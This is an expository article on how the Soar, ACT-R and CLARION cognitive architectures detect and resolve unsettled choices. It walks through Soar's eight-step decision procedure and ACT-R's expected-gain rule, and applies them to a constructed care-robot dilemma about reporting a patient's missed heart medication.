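# Impasse-driven deliberation in Soar, ACT-R and CLARION, and its use in machine ethics

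## What an impasse is and how the three architectures make a choice

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes, the same for every task, on which researchers build artificial agents or models of human thought. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes it as infrastructure rather than a method for any particular problem. The architecture stores, applies and adds to an agent's knowledge, but a programmer or the agent's own experience has to supply the content. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) expresses this division as behaviour = architecture × content. It compares the architecture to a word processor, which offers the same functions for every document but needs someone to write the text.

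Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar at Carnegie Mellon University, and its users have mostly built artificial agents with it. The psychologist John Anderson created ACT-R, which leans towards detailed models of human thought and its links to the brain. Laird calls these two the oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Ron Sun's CLARION separates intuition from explicit rules and runs both at the same time. The three architectures differ in what happens when an agent's immediately available knowledge does not settle what to do next. Soar calls this condition an impasse and responds to it by starting to deliberate.

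### Rules, working memory and the decision cycle

Soar and ACT-R both store know-how as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match working memory. Working memory is the agent's current picture of its situation, goals and intermediate results. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, long-term memory holds the general fact that cups can contain coffee or pencils, while working memory holds the fact that the cup on the desk has coffee in it.

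An agent acts by repeating a decision cycle. In Soar, the cycle chooses among operators, which are candidate actions or reasoning steps. New information arrives from perception and memory, and all the rules that match it then fire in parallel. Some rules add detail to the picture of the situation, some propose operators, and some create preferences, which are statements about an operator's merit, such as that it is acceptable or better than another. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules carry it out, and any commands go to the motor system. A plain rule-based system picks and fires one rule per cycle, whereas in Soar several rules usually contribute knowledge to each decision.

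Lehman and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a model of a baseball pitcher. The model perceives that a new batter is left-handed. One rule proposes a curve ball because there is a batter to get out, and another proposes a fast ball because this batter is left-handed. Once both pitches are proposed, another rule fires and creates a preference for the curve ball. No other rules match, so the decision procedure selects the curve ball, and in the next cycle a rule sends the throw to the motor system.

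If the rule that ranks the two pitches is deleted, the model still has two proposals but no way to choose between them, and Soar requires a single operator. An impasse, in their phrase, is what happens "when the decision cycle can't decide". More exactly, it is Soar's signal that the available knowledge is not enough to propose, select or apply an operator. Soar then creates a substate (called a subgoal in older papers), a workspace in which the agent reasons about how to resolve the impasse. The pitcher's model uses the substate to search its memory of past games, finds that someone hit a home run off a fast ball in similar conditions, and chooses the curve.

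Soar's decision procedure contains nothing about baseball. Whether it reaches a decision depends only on the pattern of preferences. This makes the impasse attractive as a general device, since the same test would apply to a choice of chess moves or a choice between two duties. It is also a serious limitation, because Soar can detect that its knowledge fails to produce a decision but has no independent check on whether a decision is good. If the ranking rule had been present but wrong, the preferences would have settled the choice and the model would have thrown the wrong pitch without any impasse.

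### Why ready knowledge needs a check

Most of what a competent agent does should need no deliberation. Deliberating takes time, and in Soar it can involve planning, searching several memories or getting information from the outside world, so an agent that did all this before every step would hardly act. An agent that never deliberated would be fast, but its choices in unfamiliar situations would be arbitrary. Laird observes that many AI systems assume they have enough knowledge to propose, choose and carry out an action, and that when this assumption fails they either decide at random or cannot proceed. The random decision seems more worrying, because an observer can see that a system has halted but cannot easily tell an arbitrary choice from a considered one.

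So the system needs a trigger, something that moves it from its ready response to deliberation when, and ideally only when, the ready response is not good enough. Soar's impasse is one kind of trigger. Others are possible, such as a threshold on the confidence of a learned component (any part whose behaviour comes from training on data).

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. It can start deliberation over a choice that needed none, which mostly wastes time, though in an emergency the agent may have no time to spare. It can also fail to fire in a case that called for deliberation. These silent cases are harder to deal with because the system produces no record that anything was wrong, so a builder who counts only the impasses that occurred will miss them.

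### Where the idea came from

Lehman and colleagues report that Newell thought theories of the mind each covered too little. Psychologists could predict how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target, and linguists could explain why certain grammatical sentences baffle readers, but nobody had to make the two explanations fit together. Newell wanted unified theories of cognition, in which one set of mechanisms would account for all cognition, and he and his students wanted the theory to run as a computer program. Around 1980, he and two of those students, Laird and Rosenbloom, began work on Soar as a candidate for such a theory.

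Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) trace Soar's ancestry to the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program of 1956, through the General Problem Solver and a series of systems built from production rules. Soar had existed as experimental software since mid-1982. Its treatment of unsettled choices goes back to Laird's doctoral thesis, *Universal Subgoaling*. (Some accounts date the thesis to 1983; the reference list in Newell and colleagues gives 1984.) Universal subgoaling means that the system can set up a goal to settle any problematic decision, including decisions about how to deliberate. Soar adds the stricter principle that the architecture creates goals only in response to impasses. It therefore plans only when it cannot settle a choice, without a programmer specifying when to stop and plan. Newell and colleagues considered this the most novel feature of the design.

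Soar's creators first called an impasse a "difficulty", and they credit the later term to research on children's subtraction. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) wanted to explain why pupils' mistakes are so often systematic. Their group had used diagnostic software to analyse several thousand pupils' tests, and for many pupils they could write down a slightly faulty procedure that reproduced the wrong answers digit for digit. They proposed that a pupil who never learned part of the correct method, or forgot it, follows the incomplete method until reaching an impasse, where a step requires something the pupil believes is impossible, such as taking one away from a zero. A typical computer program would stop there, but the pupil tends to improvise a way round the impasse, which Brown and VanLehn call a repair, and carries on.

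VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, gives an example that shows the mechanism at work. The textbooks in his sample introduced borrowing with two-column problems only. In such a problem the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, and a cautious pupil remembers both descriptions. Then the pupil meets 365 − 109. The units column needs a borrow, but the next column to the left holds the 6 and the leftmost holds the 3, so no column fits what the pupil remembers. VanLehn describes three ways out:

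- Borrow from the leftmost column, which gives 166.
- Borrow from the adjacent column, which gives the correct answer, 256.
- Skip the decrement altogether and go on, which gives 266.

Of 375 pupils with systematic errors, six consistently borrowed from the leftmost column. Another prediction was that a pupil stuck in this way might switch between repairs, since there are different ways around the same gap in the method. VanLehn reproduces one pupil's test in which all three repairs appear.

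Soar kept the outline of this account but broadened both the impasse and the response to it. A pupil reaches an impasse when an action seems impossible to carry out, while a Soar agent can also reach one when it faces a choice among several possible actions. The pupil then makes a small local patch, whereas the agent can use any of its knowledge in the substate. VanLehn saw this freedom as a weakness in a theory of human learning, because an architecture that permits any problem solving after an impasse predicts little by itself about what a person would do. People who build agents should probably be wary of it too. An impasse ensures that an agent has an occasion to deliberate, but whether the deliberation goes well depends on what the agent knows. In the pupils' case, for example, two of the three repairs to 365 − 109 are wrong.

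The subtraction research also describes silent cases, though it doesn't call them that. A pupil who doesn't know or discover that one cannot be taken away from zero has no reason to stop there. VanLehn also conjectures that errors can persist when a pupil turns a bad repair into a standing rule. The rule covers the place where the pupil used to get stuck, so the pupil works through every relevant problem wrongly and never reaches an impasse. VanLehn presents this part of the theory as speculation and had not yet built it into a computer simulation. But his account of how an impasse can disappear while the underlying mistake remains applies directly to machines that learn from their own deliberation.

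### Three ways of making a choice

Soar selects an operator only when the preferences settle the choice. When they don't, an impasse arises, and the agent deliberates in a substate using the same decision cycle. Laird contrasts this single mechanism with architectures such as CLARION, which have a separate module for reasoning about their own reasoning.

ACT-R has no impasse signal. Each production rule has a learned numerical utility, and when several rules match, ACT-R adds random noise to their utilities and fires the rule with the highest total. It therefore acts on a near tie just as it does on a clear win, and a modeller who wants the agent to stop and think must write rules for that.

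CLARION has two levels. The implicit level is a neural network that holds intuition, and the explicit level is a set of symbolic rules. Both levels evaluate the possible actions, and CLARION combines the results into one choice. It therefore uses explicit knowledge from the start, not only after intuition fails, but combining the results can hide a disagreement between the levels.

### Hybrid machine ethics and the care-robot case

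Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. A hybrid machine-ethics design combines explicit moral principles with learned moral judgment, which is attractive because each has strengths the other lacks. People can read, debate and correct explicit principles, but principles leave gaps and conflict with each other. A component trained on examples of human judgment will give some answer in almost any situation, including ones unlike anything in its training, but it may give no usable reason for the answer.

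Combining the two in one machine raises the question of when to use each. A builder could avoid the question by checking every action against every principle. This may well be the best design for simple prohibitions that a program can test quickly. It works less well when a principle needs interpretation or when two principles conflict and must be weighed, because that reasoning is slow and a working robot makes small choices all day. The alternative is to use learned judgment for ordinary choices and explicit reasoning (or a human) for unusual ones. That design needs a trigger for the switch, and much of its safety depends on the trigger being right.

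A constructed case will serve to compare the options. It describes no actual robot or patient. A care robot learns that a patient has skipped a heart drug. The patient asks it not to tell the nurse. The robot has three options:

- TELL: inform the nurse.
- KEEP SILENT: do as the patient asks.
- ASK: ask the patient for permission to tell the nurse.

Concern for the patient's health favours TELL, and respect for the patient's wishes and confidence favours KEEP SILENT. ASK may avoid this conflict, but it takes time, and if the patient refuses, the robot must choose between the other two options with less time left. The case doesn't specify which drug it is, how many doses the patient has missed or whether the patient understands the risk. Any of these facts could change what the robot ought to do, and part of the purpose of deliberation would be to find them out.

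The case also stipulates no correct answer, only that the robot should deliberate before acting, which is enough to judge a trigger by. Suppose the robot runs on Soar, and its programmer wrote a rule that prefers TELL whenever a patient misses a heart drug but wrote no rule about keeping confidences. The preferences select TELL without an impasse, so the robot tells the nurse without deliberating, and this is a silent case.

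## Detecting and resolving an unsettled choice in Soar

If a Soar robot's only relevant rule prefers TELL, the robot tells the nurse without deliberating. To predict when it would deliberate, a builder needs to know which patterns of preferences leave Soar unable to select an operator. The Soar manual describes the decision procedure in eight steps, in enough detail to work through most cases on paper.

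### From perception to preferences

Each decision cycle has five phases: input, proposal, decision, application and output. In the proposal phase, the effects of one rule may cause others to match, so rules fire in successive waves until none is left to fire, a point that Soar's developers call quiescence. The robot's rules might propose TELL and KEEP SILENT in one wave. A rule that compares the two would fire in the next wave, once both exist. Soar reads the preferences only after quiescence, so a relevant rule can still contribute even if it depends on several others.

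A preference lasts only as long as the rule behind it still matches. Suppose the robot proposes TELL because a dose is still in the dispenser. If the patient then takes the dose, the rule no longer matches and the proposal disappears. Soar goes on checking after it has selected an operator. If the preferences change so that it would now choose differently, it drops the current operator immediately and chooses again in the next decision phase. (This can't recall a message that has already gone to the nurse.)

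Soar copies acceptable preferences into working memory so that the agent's rules can test which operators are available, but it holds the rest in a separate preference memory that rules cannot test. A programmer who wants a rule to fire when two other rules create conflicting preferences about TELL must therefore also record the reasons for each preference in working memory. Otherwise, only the decision procedure can detect the conflict.

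### The eight steps

An acceptable preference makes an operator a candidate, and a reject preference removes it. Require and prohibit preferences are meant to be stronger. A require preference means that the agent can't achieve its goal unless it selects the operator, and a prohibit preference means that it can't achieve its goal if it does. Better and worse preferences compare two operators, while best and worst preferences rate one operator against all the others. An indifferent preference means that it doesn't matter which of several operators Soar selects. The decision procedure processes these types in a fixed order.

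| Step | What Soar does | How the procedure can end here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require test | Looks for required operators | A single required operator wins unless a rule also prohibits it. Two or more required operators, or one that is both required and prohibited, give a constraint failure |
| 2. Acceptable collection | Lists all operators with an acceptable preference | No exit |
| 3. Prohibit filter | Removes prohibited operators | No exit |
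| 4. Reject filter | Removes rejected operators | One candidate left: it wins. None left: no-change impasse |
| 5. Better/worse filter | Removes every candidate that is worse than another candidate | One left: it wins. None left: conflict impasse |
| 6. Best filter | If any candidate is marked best, removes those that are not | One left: it wins |
| 7. Worst filter | Removes candidates marked worst, unless all of them are | One left: it wins |
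| 8. Indifference test | Checks whether the remaining candidates are all mutually indifferent | If they are, Soar picks one, by default at random. If not, tie impasse |

The Soar manual also lists a no-change exit after each of steps 6 and 7, for when no candidates remain. Neither filter, as described, can remove the last candidate, so these exits seem unreachable.

Step 1 checks whether a required operator is prohibited, but not whether it is rejected, so one require preference overrides any number of reject preferences without an impasse. Prohibit and reject preferences have the same effect at steps 3 and 4, so the difference only appears when another rule requires the operator. A moral ban written as a reject preference is therefore much weaker than its programmer may think.

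Better preferences also take priority over best preferences, because step 5 comes before step 6. If one rule marks TELL as best and another makes ASK better than TELL, ASK wins. The manual acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive but argues that an explicit comparison of two operators should count for more than a rating of a single operator.

Newell and colleagues adopted the principle that Soar should never assume a preference, including indifference, that no rule has stated or implied. If no rule compares two operators, Soar therefore registers a tie instead of treating them as equal. On their account, a random choice is legitimate because a rule has explicitly marked the options as indifferent. The manual's demonstration program, for example, picks at random among six possible first moves in a block-stacking task. This protection depends on how the rules are written. A programmer who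 marks every operator as indifferent to keep an agent moving will get random choices and no ties, even when the choice matters a great deal. Numeric preferences also pass the indifference test, which becomes important when a learned model scores the options.

Soar's handling of indifference has changed between versions. In the 1987 design, if TELL was indifferent to ASK and ASK was indifferent to KEEP SILENT, Soar inferred that TELL was indifferent to KEEP SILENT. According to the current manual, Soar no longer makes that inference. If no rule compares TELL and KEEP SILENT directly, the current version therefore reaches a tie, whereas the 1987 design would have chosen among the three options at random.

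### Why the lists of impasses differ

The eight steps can end in any of four impasses, all of which arise while Soar is selecting an operator. Another, the operator no-change impasse, arises after selection, either because no rules carry out the selected operator or because its work isn't finished and it is still selected in the next decision phase.

Laird counts only three types because he classifies impasses by whether the agent lacks knowledge to propose, evaluate or apply operators. He groups ties and conflicts together because both concern evaluation. He omits constraint failure without giving a reason, probably because it fits badly in a classification by missing knowledge, since it arises when the agent's rules give it instructions that it cannot obey together. Laird also says that additional preferences can always eliminate an impasse over operator selection. According to the Soar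 manual, this is false of constraint failure, which suggests that he didn't have it in mind.

| Impasse | What has gone wrong | Laird's type | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State no-change | There is no operator that Soar may select | State no-change | A new acceptable or required operator |
| Tie | Nothing separates the remaining candidates | Operator tie/conflict | Preferences that favour one, remove the others or make them indifferent |
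| Conflict | Every candidate is worse than another | Operator tie/conflict | Requiring one, or rejecting or prohibiting the alternatives |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two operators, or require and prohibit the same one | Not listed | Changes that make the clashing preferences retract |
| Operator no-change | The selected operator stays selected | Operator no-change | Carrying it out, or changing the situation so that it lapses or another operator is preferred |

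Someone building a trigger should probably use the longer list, because its impasses need different resolutions. In a tie, the agent has no comparison to go on, and almost any new information might settle the choice. In a conflict, it already has comparisons that contradict each other. Adding another "better" preference won't help, because both operators will still be worse than some other operator, so the substate has to produce a stronger kind of preference. Even a stronger preference won't resolve a constraint failure. If one rule requires TELL and another prohibits it because the patient hasn't consented, the substate has to change the facts that one of the rules depends on, for example by obtaining consent.

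Constraint failure is also a later addition. It couldn't arise in Newell and colleagues' 1987 version, which had no require or prohibit preferences. The four impasses in that version were tie, conflict, no-change and rejection. A rejection impasse occurred when Soar had rejected its current choice and had nothing to replace it. The current manual treats the rejection of all candidates as a form of no-change.

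### The care robot's choice

Suppose the robot's rules propose TELL, KEEP SILENT and ASK, and no rule compares them. No rule marks any of them as required, and steps 2 to 7 leave all three in place. At step 8 there are no indifferent preferences, so Soar signals a tie and passes all three options to the substate, as the builder presumably wanted.

Suppose the rules propose only TELL and KEEP SILENT. A rule about health makes TELL better than KEEP SILENT, and a rule about confidences makes KEEP SILENT better than TELL. Each is worse than the other, so step 5 removes both. No candidates remain, and Soar signals a conflict. The same happens with a longer loop, in which TELL is better than ASK, ASK is better than KEEP SILENT, and KEEP SILENT is better than TELL.

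If one rule requires TELL and another prohibits it, Soar stops at step 1 with a constraint failure. This happens whether or not ASK is available, because Soar hasn't yet collected the other candidates.

Rules might also prohibit all three options. Perhaps TELL would breach a confidence, KEEP SILENT would neglect the patient's health, and ASK would mean waking a patient who needs to sleep. Step 3 then removes every candidate, and after step 4 Soar signals a no-change impasse, just as it would if no rule had proposed anything. For a moral agent, having only forbidden options is quite different from having none. The substate should still be able to distinguish the two cases, because the acceptable preferences for the three options remain in working memory, but the programmer has to write a rule that checks for those preferences.

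The most troubling case arises when ASK is added to the conflicting pair. TELL and KEEP SILENT are each better than the other, and no rule compares ASK with either. Step 5 removes every candidate that is worse than another, so it removes both TELL and KEEP SILENT. Because only ASK remains, Soar selects it without an impasse.

This conclusion is derived from the wording of the procedure, not from a run of the program. The Soar manual's diagram supports it, since it shows a conflict only when every candidate is worse than some other candidate. But another passage in the manual says a conflict arises when at least two operators have contradictory better or worse preferences and no rule rejects, prohibits or requires either of them. Read alone, that definition would give a conflict here with or without ASK. The two accounts can't both be right about this case, so a builder who relies on conflict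 impasses should test it on the version of Soar they intend to use.

Newell and colleagues' design would have detected the conflict. It eliminated an operator only if another operator was better than it and it was not also better than that other operator. TELL and KEEP SILENT would both have remained candidates alongside ASK, and since the three were not mutually indifferent, Soar would have reached an impasse.

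Asking the patient for permission may be the right thing for the robot to do in this case, but ASK wins only because no preference compares it with another option. If the third option had been to play some music, it would have won in the same way. Suppose that the rules also propose checking on the patient later. Step 5 still removes TELL and KEEP SILENT, and ASK and the later check then tie at step 8. Soar deliberates, but it passes only these two to the substate as the tied options, so the disagreement between health and confidence doesn't appear in the substate's description of the problem.

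### What a substate can do

When an impasse arises, Soar adds a new state, called a substate, to working memory and links it to the superstate, the state with the unsettled choice. The substate begins with a description of the impasse, including its type and the operators involved. Rules in the substate can read everything in the superstate. The substate also has its own preference memory, so the agent can propose and select reasoning steps there without disturbing the original choice.

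Soar doesn't restrict how the agent reasons in a substate, so the agent can work out the consequences of each option or ask someone for advice. Laird explains that substates have direct access to semantic memory, which holds general facts, and episodic memory, which records the agent's experiences, but not to perception or motor control. Those have to go through the topstate, the state at the top of the stack, so that reasoning there can monitor all of the agent's interactions with the outside world. In a substate, the care robot could look up the heart drug or recall what happened when the patient last skipped a dose, but it would have to go through the topstate to ask the patient a question.

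A substate affects the original choice by returning results, which are any preferences or other structures that it creates and links to a superstate. For example, if it creates a preference that makes ASK better than TELL, the decision procedure runs again with this preference included. If that settles the choice, Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except the results. Soar also tracks which facts in the superstate the reasoning relied on and withdraws the preference if those facts are no longer true. It can also compile the reasoning into a learned rule that prevents the impasse from recurring.

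If the agent gets stuck again inside the substate, Soar creates another one below it. Rules continue to match at every level of the resulting stack, so a change in the world can settle the original choice at any moment. In the Soar manual's example, an agent is deliberating about which of two blocks to move when a child throws one of them out of the window. The choice no longer matters, and the substate disappears. Laird would call this impasse resolved, while the manual calls it eliminated and adds that Soar learns nothing from it. Similarly, a nurse who walked in and noticed the untaken dose might end the care robot's deliberation.

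If a substate has stored a lasting intermediate conclusion, Soar records which facts in the superstates that conclusion depended on. When one of those facts changes, Soar discards the entire substate and creates a new one, so the agent has to start that deliberation again. According to the manual, analysis suggests that this takes less computation than finding the conclusion that has gone out of date. It also keeps the agent from reasoning about a situation that no longer exists, but it could be a problem for long deliberation in a changing environment. A care robot that based an intermediate conclusion on the patient's exact pulse might have to start again every time the reading changed.

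Deliberation also takes time, during which the agent can't select another operator in the stuck state. Laird notes that an agent can monitor the time in a substate and settle for an inferior choice, or even a random one, if it has to act. To do this, the agent needs rules for tracking the time and for what to do when it runs out. A random choice may be tolerable between routes to the next room, but for the care robot it would be better to have a fallback planned in advance, such as calling a human.

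### One tie from start to finish

Newell and colleagues give a full example with the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board to reach a target arrangement. The board starts with 2, 8 and 3 in the top row; 1, 6 and 4 in the middle row; and 7, a gap and 5 in the bottom row. In the target arrangement, 6 is in the bottom row between 7 and 5. From the starting position, the player can slide the 6 down, the 5 left or the 7 right.

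1. Rules propose the three moves, but no rule compares them. Soar signals a tie and creates a substate.
2. Default rules, which come with Soar and contain nothing specific to the puzzle, propose evaluating each move. They make the three evaluations indifferent, so that the agent doesn't get stuck over which to do first.
3. Soar selects the evaluation of the downward move. No rule can supply a score immediately, so an operator no-change impasse arises and Soar creates a second substate.
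4. In the second substate, Soar recreates the original position and tries the move there. A task-specific rule gives a score of 1 if the tile moves into its target place, −1 if it moves out of its target place, and 0 if it was out of place before and after. The 6 has moved into place, so the score is 1.
5. The score returns to the first substate as a result, and the second substate ends. Soar then evaluates the other two moves in the same way. Each moves a tile out of its target place, so each scores −1.
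6. Rules convert the scores into preferences. The downward move is better than both of the others, and those two are indifferent to each other. The tie is over, and Soar selects the downward move and makes it on the actual board.

This is look-ahead: the agent tries out each option in an internal model before committing to one. In Newell and colleagues' trace, about eight decision cycles pass between the tie and the first score. (Soar also had to select problem spaces and states in 1987, as well as operators, so the count would differ in a current version.)

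The care robot could resolve its three-way tie in the same way. It would recreate the situation in a substate, simulate telling the nurse, keeping silent and asking, and compare the outcomes. If ASK turned out better than each of the alternatives, step 5 would remove TELL and KEEP SILENT, and ASK would win, this time for a reason. But Soar supplies only the framework, so someone still has to provide a model that predicts how the patient and nurse would react and a way of scoring lost trust against a missed dose. In the eight puzzle, a single rule about tile positions is enough. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for the robot, and most of the moral difficulty seems to lie in working that out.

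Soar also ends a substate as soon as the choice above it is settled, which can cut deliberation short. Newell and colleagues describe a tie between two moves in which the agent examines one, finds a reason to reject it, and selects the other without evaluating it. This saves effort in a puzzle, but if the care robot were tied between TELL and KEEP SILENT and examined TELL first, one serious objection to telling would be enough for it to select silence, even if the objection to silence was worse. A programmer can avoid this by having the substate return no preferences until it has evaluated every option.

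Look-ahead can also fail. In the 1987 version, if the agent has tried all the evaluations and still can't choose, default rules make the tied options indifferent, and Soar picks one at random. So the robot might detect a moral tie, deliberate about it and still choose at random. For conflicts, the default is to reject all the conflicting operators. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) describes the same default for an agent that has no idea how to resolve a conflict, and the agent then looks for another candidate. In the care robot, this would remove both TELL and KEEP SILENT. But a robot that does neither has in practice kept silent, so the default isn't neutral between the two.

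More specific knowledge overrides both defaults, so a builder can and should replace them. Much less work had also gone into handling conflicts than into handling ties. Of the 55 default rules in the 1991 version, 33 set up look-ahead after a tie. Newell and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had little experience with conflict subgoals and that readers should place little confidence in their treatment of these subgoals. This is unfortunate for machine ethics, where clashes between principles are among the main things a designer would want a trigger to catch.

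### Impasses that are part of normal work

Many impasses do not involve a difficult choice. Soar programmers use the operator no-change impasse to break tasks into steps. Laird gives the example of a robot with an operator for fetching an object. No single rule carries out the whole task, so an impasse arises once Soar selects the operator. In the substate, the robot proposes smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up, and some of these lead to further substates. An operator no-change impasse also arises when an action takes several cycles to finish, and the usual response is to wait.

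The care robot would routinely produce such impasses. Once it has chosen TELL, it has to find the nurse, travel to her and deliver the message, and each of these steps may need a substate. Counting impasses would therefore greatly overestimate how often the robot faced a moral problem, because most of them would come from these routine steps. According to the Soar manual, an operator impasse doesn't necessarily indicate a problem in the program.

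A monitor should therefore record the type of each impasse and the operators involved. A constraint failure over TELL deserves attention, while an operator no-change on the way to the nurse's station usually doesn't. Even this information won't perfectly separate moral problems from routine ones. A tie may concern which corridor to take, and a moral problem can arise during an errand, such as when the robot must decide how much of the patient's story to pass on.

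### What the 1987 and 1991 papers demonstrated

The early Soar papers provide good evidence that one impasse mechanism can support many kinds of problem solving. Newell and colleagues list puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and missionaries and cannibals, routine tasks such as simple syllogisms, and partial versions of several expert systems. By 1991, Rosenbloom and colleagues had reported more than 30 search methods and five knowledge-based systems, including one for medical diagnosis and one for factory scheduling. Another system, Robo-Soar, used a camera and a robot arm to solve simple block-stacking problems.

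The clearest figures on how much work deliberation takes come from R1-Soar. It reproduced part of what R1 did, an expert system of about 3,300 rules that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. Newell and colleagues first gave R1-Soar the operators for the task but no task-specific knowledge about which to prefer, so it had to rely heavily on search. They then added rules to guide operator selection and ran the same small configuration task again.

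| Version of R1-Soar | Total rules | Decision cycles | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task-specific selection rules | 232 | 1,731 | 29 minutes |
| Two selection rules added | 234 | 243 | 4 minutes |
| Eight more added | 242 | 150 | 2.5 minutes |

Ten rules cut the number of decision cycles by more than 90%. All three versions completed the task, so the agent could make up for missing knowledge by searching, but it needed many more cycles to do so. The times reflect the hardware of the period, and by 1991 Soar was making about ten decisions a second instead of one. The ratio between the versions is more informative, though it comes from a single small task. It suggests that a few well-chosen rules about common situations could save the care robot a lot of deliberation, as long as those rules are right.

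A later version of R1-Soar covered about a quarter of R1's functions and had 34 operators. Rules carried out 26 of them directly, and the other eight needed their own problem spaces, another routine use of impasses. The system took between 70 and 196 decision cycles on 15 typical orders. Newell and colleagues attribute the variation to the amount of work in each order rather than to search, since this version had most of the knowledge it needed to choose its next step.

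Rosenbloom and colleagues also had Soar do subtraction, in a version inspired by VanLehn's work on how pupils learn it. They gave it nine basic operators, such as writing down a difference or borrowing from a column, and rules that proposed all nine in every situation. Given 22 − 3, Soar immediately reached a tie. In the substate, it evaluated the operator for writing the difference in the units column. That operator couldn't apply because 3 is larger than 2, so another impasse arose, and Soar searched for a situation in which the operator could apply. Borrowing turned the 2 into 12, Soar wrote 9, and the successful look-ahead led to a preference that broke the original tie. After further impasses, Soar reached the answer, 19.

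In this example, Soar had no test for a correct answer. It counted a problem as solved once every column had some answer in it, so the look-ahead could have settled on a wrong procedure. Rosenbloom and colleagues dealt with this by advising Soar which operators to evaluate first, so that the first answer it found would be the right one. The correctness of the outcome therefore came from the advice. Similarly, the care robot's look-ahead might confirm that TELL gets the message to the nurse, but that would not be evidence that the robot ought to have told her.

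On the whole, these demonstrations show that deliberation after an impasse can succeed when the programmer supplies suitable knowledge. Newell and colleagues say that Soar's ability to perform the tasks isn't entirely surprising, since its mechanisms are variants of ones that had already worked elsewhere in AI. The papers provide much less evidence about whether impasses arise on the right occasions. None of the tasks measures how often Soar should have deliberated but didn't.

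Rosenbloom and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect knowledge can lead directly to a bad decision, which the agent must then recover from. Robo-Soar recovered from one such error after failing to pick up a triangular prism, and learned to avoid that failure in future. Unlike a failed grip, which a camera can easily detect, a breach of confidence may leave no visible sign.

They also left open whether impasses are sufficient for deciding when an agent should reason about its own reasoning. Their examples were checking whether a goal has been achieved and monitoring progress, neither of which makes Soar start a substate automatically. A programmer can add an explicit operator for monitoring, and selecting it can lead to a substate in the usual way. But a rule must propose that operator at the right moment, so the programmer still has to decide in advance when the agent should reflect.

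## Starting deliberation in ACT-R, which has no impasse signal

Soar detects an unsettled choice by itself, whereas in ACT-R the modeller has to write the rule that starts deliberation. That rule then has to compete with the rules that would act without deliberating.

### How ACT-R picks a rule

ACT-R consists of modules that run in parallel, including modules for vision, the hands, the current goal and declarative memory, which stores facts. Each module communicates through a buffer, a part of working memory that holds one item, called a chunk, at a time. The rules can access only these buffers. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) compare this limit with human awareness, which includes a fact the person has just remembered but not the rest of long-term memory.

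On each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds, ACT-R compares the conditions of its rules with the contents of the buffers, selects one of the rules that match and fires it. ACT-R's developers call the selection step conflict resolution, but "conflict" here only means that more than one rule matches and is unrelated to Soar's conflict impasse.

In Soar, a rule about health and a rule about confidences can both fire, and the decision procedure uses the preferences from both. In ACT-R, if one rule leads to TELL and the other to KEEP SILENT, the two compete and only one fires, so the other has no effect on that step. The robot won't weigh the two principles against each other unless the modeller writes rules that do so.

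ACT-R may also find no matching rule. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), who rebuilt the core of the architecture in a logic programming language, write in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* that the system then waits for the next event and tries to match its rules again. Soar would signal a no-change impasse here. An ACT-R care robot in a completely unfamiliar situation would do nothing until something in its buffers changed.

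### When the older equation favours deliberation

Up to version 5.0, ACT-R ranked the matching rules by their expected gain:

E = PG − C

P is the probability that the agent will reach its goal if it fires the rule. C is the expected effort of getting there, usually measured in seconds. G is the value of the goal, expressed as the time the agent is willing to spend on it. Gall and Frühwirth give 20 seconds as the usual setting. ACT-R estimates P from experience as the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and C as the total effort divided by the number of attempts.

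Suppose a care robot has two rules for handling a patient's request. One starts a deliberate procedure that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 2 seconds. The other gives a quick answer that succeeds 70% of the time and takes half a second. At G = 20, the deliberate rule scores 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 and the quick rule scores 0.7 × 20 − 0.5 = 13.5, so the robot deliberates. At G = 5, the scores are 2.5 and 3.0, so the robot answers quickly. Deliberation adds 0.2 to the probability of success but takes 1.5 seconds longer, so the deliberate rule scores higher only when 0.2G is more than 1.5, or G is above 7.5.

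This is a sensible way to decide whether deliberation is worth the time. Soar has no built-in equivalent and deliberates over trivial ties just as it does over serious ones. The weakness of ACT-R's method is that P and C are averages over all past uses of a rule. If the quick rule has mostly handled routine requests, it still has a good record when a patient asks the robot to hide a missed dose of a heart drug. The equation therefore can't pick out an unusual case unless the rules' conditions already do.

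G is a problem too, because the modeller sets it, and a robot that should deliberate more about heart drugs than about pillows needs a way to raise it. The 1998 version of ACT-R did adjust G, but only for subgoals. *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R* (Rudin and Duek, 2015), a handout that reproduces pages from a chapter by Anderson, Lebiere and Lovett, explains the calculation. A subgoal is worth rG − b, where r is the chance of reaching the main goal after completing the subgoal and b is the further cost. In the chapter's algebra example, the main goal is worth 18, r is two thirds and b is 3 seconds, so the subgoal is worth 9. The care robot's deliberate rule would still win at that value. One level further down, with the same r and b, the value drops to 3 and the quick rule wins. An agent built this way thinks less carefully about questions nested deeper in its task, which is reasonable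 for algebra but a bad idea for moral questions.

That version of ACT-R also abandoned a goal if no matching rule had a positive expected gain. It then recorded a failure and returned to the goal above. This resembles an impasse, but it happened when no option was worthwhile, rather than when there was no reason to choose one option over another. Two rules with expected gains of 16 and 15.9 would not have triggered it, even though the gains are nearly equal.

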